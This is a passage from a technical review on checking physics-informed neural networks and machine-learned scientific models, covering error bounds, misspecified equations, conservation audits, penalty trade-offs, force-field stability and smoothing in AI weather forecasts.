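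They tested the method on a small PINN for Poisson's equation on a disk. Without the penalty, the upper bound was about 100 times the actual error, and a strong penalty brought it as close as they wished. They also tried a square with a notch of varying angle and an equation that combines diffusion, flow and reaction. The unpenalised bound was about ten times too high, and a penalty of 100 made it tight. For this equation, the constants alone separate the upper and lower bounds by a factor of about 50, even if the auxiliary problem is solved exactly on the true domain.

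The guarantee also depends on solving the auxiliary equation accurately. On a mesh with 128 divisions per side, the computed upper bound fell as much as 20% below a finer reference calculation on the true domain. The shortfall disappeared at 1,024 divisions.

Functional majorants replace the auxiliary equation with a guess. For a rod of length 1 with conductivity 1, a heat source $f$, a cold end at $x=0$ and insulation at $x=1$, take any candidate $v$ with $v(0)=0$ and any function $y$ with $y(1)=0$. Integration by parts gives

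$$\|u'-v'\|\;\le\;\|y-v'\|+\frac2\pi\,\|f+y'\|.$$

The function $y$ is a guess at the true slope. The bound holds for any guess, but a poor guess makes it larger. If the guess is perfect, the last term is zero and the bound is exact. For the staircase that ends at 5, where $f=0$, the guess $y=0$ gives a bound of 6.1, which is the exact error in the slope. The continuous mean squared residual gives a bound of 71.

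*Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (2024) uses a majorant as the training loss and reports more stable training on elliptic equations, such as those for steady heat conduction, than with the usual residual or energy losses. In *Astral* (2024), the network outputs both the solution and the auxiliary function. The paper argues that this guarantees an error smaller than the observed loss, but the guarantee requires accurate integrals. For example, a step that fits between the sampling points has zero slope at all of them, so with $f=0$ and $y=0$ a sampled majorant would be zero. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) addresses this problem by using interval arithmetic and adaptive splitting to compute guaranteed values for such integrals.

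Good constants are available mainly for linear equations:

| Equation | Constants |
|---|---|
| Convection with exactly matching ends | $M=1$, $\omega=0$ |
| Heat equation on a rod of length 1, both end temperatures exact | $M=1$, $\omega=-\pi^2$ |
| Steady diffusion with zero boundary values | 1 divided by the lowest conductivity |

*Exact and approximate error bounds for physics-informed neural networks* (2024) lists the cases where earlier work had computable bounds on the error at each point: linear ordinary differential equations, certain nonlinear ones, and first-order linear PDEs. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) covers Stokes flow, the slow motion of a very viscous fluid. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) combines error estimates of this kind with guaranteed bounds on the residual, initial and boundary errors to bound the solution error.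 For many nonlinear problems, such as Burgers' equation near a shock, the known constants in these estimates are too large to be useful.

### When the equation is wrong

These bounds all measure the distance to the solution of the equation the user entered, so they can't detect a mistake in that equation, such as a flow speed of 49 that should have been 50.

*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* changed one coefficient in each system before training, usually by 5% to 100%. The table shows the results of doubling it. The last column compares each network with a PINN trained on the intended coefficient. The cavity is the box with a sliding lid.

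| System | Loss, intended coefficient | Loss, doubled coefficient | Difference in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.011 | 0.0007 | 5% |
| Cavity, Reynolds number 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | 42% |
| Cavity, Reynolds number 400 | 0.0088 | 0.0071 | 71% |
| Convection–diffusion | 0.000006 | 0.000021 | 26% |

The loss was lower with the wrong coefficient than with the correct one for Burgers' equation and the faster cavity flow. In the other two systems it was two to four times higher, but a user without the baseline would have no reason to find a loss of 0.000021 suspicious.

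The cavity differences probably overstate the effect of the wrong coefficient. At a Reynolds number of 400, a 5% change in the coefficient came with a 32% difference. In single runs compared with a baseline at a Reynolds number of 100, a network trained at 90 differed by 62% and one trained at 50 by only 13%. Networks trained with the same wrong value disagreed with one another more than they differed from the baseline. Randomness in training must account for much of this variation, and comparing several correctly specified networks would show how much. The baseline itself had an error of almost 20% in vertical velocity against a standard benchmark. The convection–diffusion results are more convincing because the difference grows steadily with the change in the coefficient, from 2% to 41%.

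The paper's parameter sweep freezes the network and evaluates its residual at 31 values of the coefficient. The residual was smallest between 100 and 105 for cavity networks trained at a Reynolds number of 100, and between 145 and 155 for those trained at 150. For the stream, a network that computes $\sin(x-49t)$ has a mean squared residual of $\tfrac12(c-49)^2$ at speed $c$, which is smallest at 49. The sweep therefore detects that the code used a speed of 49 when the documentation gives 50, but not that the modeller was wrong about the stream's actual speed.

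### Learned coefficients

When a coefficient is unknown, the network can estimate it from measurements while learning the solution. The measurements can then reveal that the equation is wrong, but a good fit alone does not show that the coefficient is right.

Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, studies this on the heat equation with the exact solution

$$u(x,t)=\sum_{n=1,3,5}c_n\sin(n\pi x)\,e^{-\alpha_n(n\pi)^2t}.$$

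The model assumes that all three components have the same diffusivity $\alpha$. When all three diffusivities are 0.010, the fit recovers that value. When they are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, the fit gives 0.0070. The prediction error is still only 1.36 times the measurement noise, and with noisier data the error falls below the noise. Fock describes 0.0070 as 30% wrong, relative to 0.010, although no single value would be right for this system.

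The proposed diagnostic checks the trained model in three ways. One check looks at whether the misfit is just noise. For each measurement, let $r_i$ be the difference between data and prediction, $\chi_i$ the prediction's sensitivity to $\alpha$, and $\sigma^2$ the estimated noise variance. The test averages

$$d_i=\frac{\chi_i^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right)+\frac{r_i}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial\alpha^2}.$$

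If the model is correct, $r_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so the average should be close to zero. The average moves away from zero if, for instance, the misfit is largest where the prediction depends most on $\alpha$.

Another check tests whether the experiment could have revealed a particular alternative, such as a separate diffusivity $\alpha_5$ for the third component. It computes $T_5$, the square of the ratio of $\alpha_5$ to the standard error achievable with the data. If $T_5$ is below 1, the standard error is larger than $\alpha_5$ itself. The table gives results for 30 simulated data sets in each case.

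| Data | Misfit test rejects the model | $T_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 1 of 30 | 2,159 |
| Model wrong | 30 of 30 | 2,378 |
| Model correct, third component almost absent | 2 of 30 | 0.216 |
| Model wrong only for the almost absent component | 2 of 30 | 0.216 |

The misfit test can't distinguish the last two cases, and the low $T_5$ indicates that the user shouldn't rely on the test when it detects no misfit. The remedy is a different experiment that excites the third component more strongly. However, the user has to name the alternative in advance.

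The remaining check refits the coefficient on separate time windows, because a constant should have the same value in each. With the wrong model, the estimate drifted from 0.0093 in the first quarter to 0.0066 in the last, and the check rejected the model on all 30 data sets. It also rejected the correct model on 11 of 200 data sets.

A misfit test can reject a correct equation because the network's training is unfinished. Fock trained a network with a separate field for each component, which made its equation correct, but the test still rejected the network's fit in 30 of 200 runs. It rejected a conventional fit of the same equation in only 4 of the 200. In the original set of 30 runs, the network had underestimated the fastest diffusivity by 13% on average. It is therefore worth repeating the fit with a conventional method before concluding that the equation is wrong.

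The misfit test becomes much weaker when the noise exceeds about 7% of the signal, and it gives false alarms when the noise is correlated in time. It also missed a heat-loss term of one particular strength in 28 of 30 data sets, while the window check caught it in all 30. Simpler tests for patterns in the residuals also caught that case, and did as well as the misfit test on the main examples. All these results come from a single one-dimensional heat equation, mostly with independent noise, so the error rates may be quite different for a real experiment.

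## What do conservation and constraint checks add?

Many physical equations describe a budget for some quantity, such as mass or heat. Let $u$ be the amount per unit length, $F$ the flow to the right and $s$ the source. Integrating $u_t+F_x=s$ over the stretch from $a$ to $b$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_a^b u\,dx \;=\; F(a,t)-F(b,t)+\int_a^b s\,dx.$$

The amount inside a region changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what the sources supply. In one dimension, the flows are measured at the region's two ends. In two or three dimensions, the net flow through the region's boundary replaces those two terms.

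For a smooth network, the imbalance in this budget equals the residual integrated over the stretch, so a conservation check adds no new physics. It helps because the user can compute the imbalance without sampling the residual. The wrong solution for the two-material rod passes a residual test at random points, but its heat budget is off by $\tfrac14$ for every stretch that contains the joint.

Integration also lets errors of opposite sign cancel. On the staircase rod, no heat crosses either end and there is no source, so the budget for the whole rod balances exactly. It also balances for each fifth of the rod, because the graph is level at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and no heat crosses those points. It doesn't balance for each tenth. For example, 10 units of heat flow from the second tenth into the first, and none crosses the other end of either. An audit should therefore use boxes of several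 sizes in several positions.

### Auditing a finished solution

If the problem prescribes the flow through the outer boundary, the audit should use that value rather than the network's own. One example is the wave that leaves the convection domain on the right and never re-enters on the left. The budget balances if the audit uses the network's own end values, because the dye did flow out. But the periodic condition requires equal inflow and outflow, so the total should stay at zero. Instead it rises to 2 halfway through the first lap, then returns to zero once the wave has gone. A user who compares only the first and last totals would miss the error.

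The zero function passes this audit at all times, since a full sine wave also totals zero. It helps to check a second conserved quantity, $\int u^2dx$, which stays at $\pi$ for the convection equation with periodic boundaries. The wave that fades steadily until $T=5$ has a mean squared residual of only 0.02, but by $t=2.5$ this integral has fallen to a quarter of its correct value.

In *MUSA-PINN*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked whether PINNs conserved flow in simulations of steady flow through winding heat-exchanger channels. The flow rate must be the same at every cross-section, so they plotted it along the channel relative to its value at the inlet. In several PINNs the rate varied, including one whose loss enforced the flow balance at the boundaries. That network had a velocity error of 45% in a channel shape called a gyroid.

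Their own method adds a penalty on the net flow out of many spheres inside the channel. This cut the average mass error across the gyroid's cross-sections by 97% compared with the best alternative and reduced the velocity error to 6%. In a harder channel, the velocity error was 15% with only large spheres and 90% with only small ones. The large spheres may have mattered so much because small leaks add up. If each of 100 slices loses 1% of the flow, only 37% reaches the outlet. The pointwise residual was still necessary, because removing it raised the error in the harder channel from 12% to 44%.

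An audit also has numerical errors. *SAGE-PINN* (2026) builds mass conservation into its network, but an independent integration of the flow showed drifts of 0.003% to 0.006% across 40 cases, which the paper attributes to the integration and to rounding. *Label-Free Finite-Volume-Residual Training of Attention Graph Neural Networks for Coupled Thermo-Fluid Fields* (2026) leaves symmetry planes out of its mass balance because the diagnostic computed a small outflow there even for the conventional reference simulation. Running the audit on a trusted solution first shows how large an imbalance must be to be meaningful.

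### Why a penalty invites a trade

With a soft constraint, breaking the constraint can lower the total loss. Suppose a network that obeys a constraint exactly can't get its mean squared equation residual below 0.01. If it violates the constraint by an amount $s$ between 0 and 1, the residual falls to $0.01(1-s)^2$. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, training minimises

$$0.01\,(1-s)^2+\lambda s^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad s=\frac{0.01}{0.01+\lambda}.$$

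With $\lambda=0.001$, the training loss is lowest at a violation of 0.91, where the equation residual is about 0.00008. That residual is about 120 times smaller than that of the network that obeys the constraint, so someone who compares residuals would prefer the network that violates it. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest at a violation of only 0.01, and the two residuals are nearly equal.

The same ordering holds in general if both networks reach their global minima. The best constraint-obeying network has zero penalty, so its total loss equals its equation residual. The penalised network's total loss can't be higher than that, and its equation residual is only part of its total loss, so its residual can't be higher either.

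In *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a related trade-off between conservation and solution accuracy. They trained PINNs on four one-dimensional equations, with 100 solution values each, and penalised errors in conserved integrals such as total mass.

| Penalty weight | Average solution error | Average conservation error |
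|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.22 |

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) found a similar conflict in a model of a distillation process, and the best weight depended on the problem. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) tried 30 combinations of penalty weights, but even the smallest violation was orders of magnitude larger than with a hard constraint. A penalty can also fall to zero at its sample points while the constraint fails between them, as *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) observed for a curve that should never decrease.

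### Matched pairs of hard and soft solvers

Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested how often the equation residual favours a solver that breaks a constraint. The first problem is a steady swirling flow in a disk:

$$\nu\nabla^2\omega-\mathbf u\cdot\nabla\omega+S=0,\qquad \omega=-\nabla^2\psi,\qquad \psi=0\ \text{on the rim}.$$

The vorticity $\omega$ measures local spin, the stream function $\psi$ gives the velocity $\mathbf u=(\psi_y,-\psi_x)$, and a ring-shaped source $S$ drives the flow. A hard-constrained network outputs $\psi$ and computes $\omega$ from it, so the second equation always holds. A soft-constrained network outputs both, and its training loss includes a penalty with a weight of 0.001 when they violate that equation.

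Musah proposes an admissibility gate that candidates must pass before anyone compares their residuals. It uses 6,000 new points inside the disk and 1,024 on the rim, and has four conditions:

- the mean squared mismatch between $\omega$ and $-\nabla^2\psi$ is at most 0.000001;
- the mean of $\psi^2$ on the rim is at most 0.000001;
- the integral of $\mathbf u\cdot\nabla\omega$ is at most 5% of the integral of its absolute value;
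- the enstrophy, or total squared vorticity, is at least 0.0001.

The third condition is a conservation check. No fluid crosses the rim, so the flow can only move vorticity around inside the disk, and the integral must be zero. The fourth condition excludes fields that are almost zero.

In the disk, the soft network had a slightly lower residual than the hard network (0.00601 against 0.00609), but its mean squared mismatch was 3.3. Raising the penalty weight to 1 lowered the mismatch to 0.0071, which still failed the gate, and raised the residual to 0.112. At the global minimum, the soft network's residual couldn't have exceeded the hard network's, so optimisation must have failed as well.

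The main evidence comes from two other problems: steady heat conduction in a square, with the heat flow as a separate output, and a steady, one-dimensional Burgers' equation with a source, with the slope as a separate output. Musah trained 32 matched pairs on each, using four network designs and eight random seeds. In 53 of the 64 pairs (23 for heat conduction and 30 for Burgers' equation), the soft solver had the lower residual but failed the gate, while the hard solver passed. In the nine exceptions for heat conduction, the soft solver satisfied the identity closely enough to pass.

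Musah then repeated the Burgers comparison with six families of models, including a weak-form PINN and two neural operators. The result was the same in 46 of 48 pairs. These runs show that the effect isn't limited to one architecture, but they all use the same one-dimensional problem. They also all use the weak penalty of 0.001, which favours this outcome.

The counts show that a solver that broke the constraint could have the lower residual. Musah doesn't report solution errors for the pairs, so we can't tell whether the hard solver was more accurate. In those pairs, the hard solver's residual was typically 20 to 34 times the soft solver's, so some hard solutions may have been poor too.

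This is a single-author preprint with several internal inconsistencies. The residual margin in the disk is 9.37% in the text, but the values in the table differ by about 1.3%. A breakdown of the 53 cases by network design adds up to 43. According to the text, the budget check never rejected a hard solver, but the text also attributes the two exceptions among the 48 pairs to such rejections. The general argument about penalties doesn't depend on these numbers, but the 83% rate needs replication.

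### Deleting the source

The gate missed one kind of error. Musah added a term that pulled the vorticity towards four spots chosen in advance, as a researcher might do to encourage an expected pattern. The resulting field passed all four conditions. Musah then removed the source $S$ that drives the flow, kept everything else, and trained again. The new field also passed, and its enstrophy was 0.569, compared with 0.601 before. About 95% of the apparent structure had therefore come from the template. (The abstract gives 97%, and a later passage gives the second enstrophy as 0.249, which would make it 41%.)

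Even with the source present, the template run was far from correct. The reference solution's enstrophy is 15.7, about 26 times the run's. The run's mean squared residual was 0.087, while a field of zeros would score about 0.18, so comparing the run with the zero function would have raised suspicion. The source-deletion test also shows where the pattern came from, which no check on a single trained field can establish. The test requires a second training run and suits any model with a built-in assumption about the solution.

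The disk problem has another gap because it fixes $\psi$ on the rim but not $\omega$. If we add a constant $c$ to the vorticity of the ring-shaped solution and $c(1-r^2)/4$ to its stream function, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, the result still satisfies all the stated equations. It also passes the gate, which can check only the constraints that someone has written down. The reference solver supplies the missing condition by setting the vorticity to zero outside the disk.

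### Building conservation into the model

A hard constraint prevents training from lowering other loss terms by violating the constraint. For incompressible flow in two dimensions, the network can output a stream function $\psi$ instead of the velocity. With $\mathbf u=(\psi_y,-\psi_x)$, the divergence is $\psi_{yx}-\psi_{xy}=0$ for any network parameters. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) uses a similar construction. For shallow water, where total mass must stay constant, it subtracts the average from each predicted change in water height.

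That subtraction conserves the total but not the mass in each part of the domain. A finite-volume design conserves both by predicting one flux for each face between two cells. Whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so the internal fluxes cancel when summed over the domain. *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* (2026) treats this as essential for learned schemes. The predicted fluxes can still be wrong, and the model then puts mass in the wrong places even though the total is conserved.

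Projection corrects a prediction after the network has made it. Baez and colleagues shift all values at a given time by the same amount, so that their sum matches the known total. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of shallow-water waves, this reduced the error in the conserved total from 4.04 to 0.00001, but the solution error fell only from 8.7% to 8.2%. Training took 6.5 times as long on average in one dimension and 33 times as long in two.

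Predictions with the right total lie on a plane that also contains the true solution. Correcting the total moves a prediction to the nearest point on that plane. This can't increase its distance from the true solution, but the gain is small because it removes only the part of the error perpendicular to the plane. On a domain of length 1, the mean squared error falls by the square of the missing mass, so correcting a prediction that is short by 0.01 lowers the error by 0.0001, however wrong its shape is.

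Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, distribute the correction according to the model's uncertainty. Their method, ProbConserv, starts from a model that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the values on a grid. If the matrix $G$ computes the total and $b$ is its correct value, the corrected mean is

$$\tilde\mu=\mu-\Sigma G^{T}\big(G\Sigma G^{T}\big)^{-1}(G\mu-b).$$

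For example, if two equal cells are short by 0.1 in total and their variances are 9 and 1, the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.01. The researchers tested the method on fluid seeping through a porous material, where a larger exponent $m$ gives a sharper front, and on the Stefan problem, where the front is a jump. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.0001.

| Problem | No constraint | Equal shift | ProbConserv |
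|---|---|---|---|
| Porous medium, $m=1$ | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Porous medium, $m=6$ | 7.67 | 7.61 | 10.4 |
| Stefan problem | 53.8 | 51.8 | 18.9 |

With $m=6$, ProbConserv increased the error, while the equal shift, which conserves the total just as exactly, lowered it slightly. ProbConserv reduced the error behind the front but increased it just ahead of it. Hansen and colleagues prove that their correction always brings the prediction closer to the truth when errors are weighted in proportion to the model's certainty, but their proof doesn't cover the ordinary mean squared error.

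On the Stefan problem, adding the equation's residual to the loss as a penalty increased the conservation error from 0.013 to 0.017 and raised the mean squared error.

Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, apply the correction during training as well as afterwards. Training then takes about twice as long as it does without constraints. With a different base model, the mean squared error on the Stefan problem fell from 0.00425 to 0.00186. On the porous-medium problem it rose from 0.000079 to 0.000096.

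A harder version of the porous-medium problem uses a nonlinear conservation constraint. With exponents between 3 and 4, the uncertainty-weighted correction had about 90 times the error of the unweighted one and was worse than no constraint. On the Stefan problem, the weighted correction was better by a factor of two. Both corrections conserve the total exactly, so the differences in error come entirely from where they put the missing mass. Utkarsh and colleagues leave conservation in smaller regions to future work.

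### The right total in the wrong place

An exact total mass doesn't determine the position of a front, because a block of height 1 that ends at 0.5 has the same mass as one of height 1.25 that ends at 0.4. In the Stefan experiment, the equal shift gave exactly the right mass, but the predicted front was still too far to the left, and the shift added mass ahead of the true front, where there should be none. ProbConserv's estimates were centred on the true position, because the base model was least certain near the front and most of the correction went there.

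Balancing the budget in every small box doesn't always rule out a spurious solution either. The false stationary jump in Burgers' equation has a flux of $\tfrac12$ on both sides, so it passes every such check, and only an entropy condition excludes it. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) penalises imbalances in boxes of space and time, which remains meaningful at a genuine shock.

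The user must also know which quantity is conserved. For smooth solutions of Burgers' equation, both $u$ and $\tfrac12u^2$ obey exact conservation laws. At a shock where $u$ drops from 1 to 0, conserving $u$ gives the correct speed of $\tfrac12$, while conserving $\tfrac12u^2$ gives $\tfrac23$. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same problem for the shallow-water equations, where momentum is conserved and velocity isn't. An audit based on the wrong quantity would reject the correct shock, and a hard constraint on that quantity would force the network to learn a shock with the wrong speed.

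Friction causes a similar difficulty for networks that conserve energy by design. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that few engineered systems conserve energy and that these networks can't represent energy loss. Such a network would have to predict that a pendulum keeps swinging, even if it was trained on one that slows to a stop.

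## What do tests on held-out physics show about models trained on data?

Many scientific models learn from solved examples or measurements instead of an equation. A weather model learns to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one by lowering its average error on decades of past weather. That average error is also only a proxy for the goal. Forecasters need predicted storms to have the right strength, and chemists need simulations that run for millions of steps, but the loss includes neither requirement.

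Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, and a model is usually tested on them with the same error measure used to train it. In a test on held-out physics, the user instead chooses a property that the loss doesn't contain, computes it from the model's output, and compares it with theory, measurement or a trusted simulation. A conservation audit is such a test only if the loss has no penalty for imbalance, because a property in the loss isn't held out.

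A model may fail because the loss favours the wrong behaviour, in which case more data won't help. It may also fail because the data lack the information needed to get the tested property right, which a better loss won't supply. Changing only the data or only the loss can show which explanation is correct.

### Force fields that collapse

A force field computes the force on each atom in a material from the positions of all the atoms. Molecular dynamics uses these forces to move the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict these forces. The loss is the average error in the forces, and usually the energies, over a set of stored atomic arrangements.

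Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested nine such networks. For liquid water, they used 10,000 arrangements of 64 molecules for training and validation, then ran five simulations of 500 picoseconds with each network. They checked the radial distribution function, which describes how the density of atoms varies with distance from a given atom, and counted a run as unstable once this function departed too far from the reference. For runs that stayed stable for at least 100 picoseconds, they also computed the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast molecules wander.

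| Network | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time (ps) | Error in oxygen distribution | Error in diffusion (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine networks, but its simulations collapsed after 25 picoseconds on average. SphereNet had the highest force error and completed every run. Its simulations of water were stable but inaccurate, with a diffusion error of 2.23, which is almost what one would get if the molecules never moved.

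The collapses began with a few atoms in an impossible arrangement. The network predicted extreme forces there, and the damage soon spread through the whole system. A test set can easily miss such a fault, just as random points can miss a small region with a large residual. A long simulation is more likely to encounter it. Assuming independent steps, a network that fails badly on one arrangement in 100,000 would fail about five times in a run of 500,000 steps. In a real run, each step depends on the last, so one bad force can also push the atoms into even less familiar arrangements.

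The main problem for these networks was too little information about the forces that should push atoms apart. Their training data came from water at equilibrium, where atoms almost never come too close together. Increasing the training set to 90,000 arrangements didn't make GemNet-T stable, and neither did a shorter time step. Fu and colleagues cite other work in which more data did make GemNet more stable, but that data set included distorted molecules. The network design also matters, because NequIP was stable on water after training on only 1,000 arrangements.

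### Forces that derive from no energy

Real forces between atoms are the negative gradient of a potential energy $V$, $f=-\partial V/\partial r$. A network can output $V$ and differentiate it to get the forces, which makes energy conservation a hard constraint. Outputting the forces directly is typically two to three times faster, but those forces can do net work around a closed loop, violating energy conservation.

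Take a particle on a spring in a plane, and add a small sideways error to the force:

$$f = -k\,(x,y)+\varepsilon\,(-y,x).$$

If the particle circles anticlockwise at radius $R$, the error always pushes it forwards and adds $2\pi\varepsilon R^2$ of energy per lap. The total energy of the orbit is $kR^2$, so it grows by a fraction $2\pi\varepsilon/k$ each lap. With $\varepsilon/k=0.004$, the force is wrong by 0.4%, but the energy grows by 2.5% per lap and doubles after about 28 laps. An error of the same size that changed direction at random would mostly cancel out, but it would give the same training loss.

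Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, describe two tests for this fault. One uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every force with respect to every position. It must be symmetric if the forces derive from an energy, so the quantity

$$\lambda=\frac{\|J-J^{T}\|}{2\,\|J\|}$$

should be zero. For the spring it is almost exactly $\varepsilon/k$. It was 0.004 for PET-NC, a direct-force network that they trained on water, and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose model.

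The other test simulates an isolated system, whose total energy should stay constant. PET-NC heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and ORB heated it ten times faster. Even at the slower rate, water at 300 K would pass its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds. A PET network that derived its forces from an energy showed no such drift. The average force errors of the two PET networks, 24.8 and 19.4 meV/Å, do not indicate this difference.

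Simulations often include a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a chosen temperature and can hide the fault. With a strong thermostat that rescales all velocities together, ORB's average temperature was within about 1 K of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold. At equilibrium, all atoms should have the same temperature. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately can correct this, but one strong enough to bring PET-NC within 0.2 K of the target slowed diffusion by a factor of about five.

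Unlike a penalised PINN, which can lower its residual by violating a constraint, PET-NC had a force error about 30% higher than that of the energy-conserving network. It had relevant data, since all its training forces derived from an energy, but its loss gave no extra weight to the errors that add up over time. Bigi and colleagues recommend a network that supplies both direct and energy-derived forces. Applying the energy-derived forces at every eighth step gave results almost indistinguishable from a fully conserving simulation, and took only about 20% longer than direct forces alone.

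Fu and colleagues found a similar contrast on a small peptide. GemNet-T, which conserves energy, completed all six of its 5-nanosecond simulations. Its direct-force variant completed none, although its force error was slightly lower. The completed runs still gave inaccurate free energies, partly because the simulations rarely reached arrangements that were rare in the training data. A model can conserve energy and still calculate it incorrectly, as the searches that exploited a learned kinetic energy also showed.

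### Where current force fields stand

Several newer benchmarks include tests of this kind. *MLIP Arena* (2025) compares predicted forces with differences in predicted energy and checks that atoms repel each other strongly at short distances. *MLIPAudit* (2025) simulates large biomolecules for 100 picoseconds and checks for temperature spikes and drifting hydrogen atoms. *ILMlip* (2026) uses a suite called PESCERT, which checks fourteen properties of the energy, including smoothness.

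Fully trained energy-conserving models can now have very low energy drift. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports thousandths of a millielectronvolt per atom per picosecond for silicon. PET-NC's heating of water corresponds to about 0.9 in the same units, counting kinetic energy alone. An incompletely trained copy of the silicon model drifted over 100 times more than the fully trained one, so the result applies to a particular set of weights, not to the design.

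In *MolCryst-MLIPs* (2026), nine models for molecular crystals all conserved energy almost perfectly. Each run lasted 25 picoseconds and started from the most stable crystal form, so these results don't establish stability over nanoseconds or in less favourable structures. A GemNet-T simulation of water also ran for about that long before it collapsed.

Gaps in the training data remain a major cause of error. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply on molecules and surfaces when the training set contained only bulk materials. Adding molecules and surfaces to the training set considerably improved predictions of catalytic reactions.

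*ILMlip* tests its models against melting points, which its training data don't contain. For seven metals and salts, the average error was 58 K. The models did less well on amorphous materials, where even the largest model's force error was 19% of the typical spread in the forces. Part of the error comes from the quantum-mechanical method behind the training data, which is known to underestimate the density of molten salts. A network that imitated this method perfectly would make the same mistake, and only a comparison with measurements, not more examples from the same method, could reveal it.

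### Why squared error favours blurred weather

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability. The wind will reach 30 m/s in the town it hits and 10 m/s in the other. A forecaster who picks a town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 m/s in both towns, so the expected squared error is 200. Forecasting 20 m/s for both towns is always wrong by 10 m/s, so the squared error is 100. This is the lowest expected squared error any forecast can have, even though 20 m/s never occurs in either town.

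Mean absolute error can be worse. If a storm will hit one of ten towns with equal probability, the best-scoring forecast is 10 m/s everywhere, which contains no storm. Its average error is 2 m/s, compared with 3.6 m/s for a forecast that places the storm in one town. In both examples the objective causes the problem, and more training data from the same uncertain situation would only make the model blur its forecasts more reliably.

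Blurring removes fine detail first. Averaging two equally likely waves of length $\lambda$, a distance $s$ apart, produces a wave with $\cos^2(\pi s/\lambda)$ times the energy of either one. If their positions differ by 200 km, a wave 4,000 km long keeps 98% of its energy and one 400 km long disappears. A power spectrum, which gives the energy at each wavelength, shows this loss.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined Pangu-Weather, an early AI model trained with mean absolute error on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km, although its grid spacing was only about 28 km. The physics-based model of the European forecasting centre ECMWF showed no such loss. Pangu-Weather also forecast a weaker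 Typhoon Doksuri, where lower central pressure means a stronger storm. More than five days ahead, it forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa, while the ECMWF model forecast 957 hPa and the observed value was 944 hPa.

Averaging over possible outcomes can't fully explain why Pangu-Weather loses fine detail. Bonavita compared its forecasts with the mean of an ECMWF ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. After 12 to 24 hours, the ensemble mean still had the fine detail that Pangu-Weather had lost, but after five days it had lost large-scale energy that Pangu-Weather kept. Networks tend to learn smooth patterns more easily, which may account for some of Pangu-Weather's early loss of detail.

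### Wind and pressure

Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences nearly balances the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. The wind that would balance them exactly is the geostrophic wind,

$$u_g=-\frac1f\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial y},\qquad v_g=\frac1f\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x},$$

where $\Phi$ is the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity, and $f$ is about 0.0001 per second in mid-latitudes. A user can compute this wind from a model's pressure forecast and compare it with the wind the model predicts. The two should differ slightly, because the remainder (the ageostrophic wind) is linked to rising air and rain.

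In Pangu-Weather, the geostrophic and ageostrophic parts of the wind were both too weak, but the ageostrophic part had weakened more. This left the forecast wind too close to geostrophic balance, so a test for large imbalances alone would have missed the problem. Upward and downward motion over the oceans was about 40% weaker than in comparable physics-based forecasts. These averages cover only a few days in September 2023, but one would expect weaker vertical motion from a model that smooths out the less predictable part of the flow.

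A realistic balance between wind and pressure doesn't guarantee a strong enough storm either. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) found that several AI models underestimated the strongest winds of Storm Ciarán. The study couldn't attribute this to a broken balance. A more likely cause was an error in the pressure pattern itself, which winds can match while still being too weak.

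Noise causes the opposite problem. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) examined Bris, which uses a finer grid over one region. Bris had too much energy at the smallest scales and departed unrealistically from geostrophic balance. Smoothing its output improved the balance considerably, because the geostrophic wind depends on the slope of a pressure surface, and short ripples are steeper than long ones of the same height. A one-metre ripple with a wavelength of 20 km changes the geostrophic wind by about 31 m/s, while the same ripple at 2,000 km changes it by only 0.3 m/s. The test result therefore depends on the scale at which the user applies the test.

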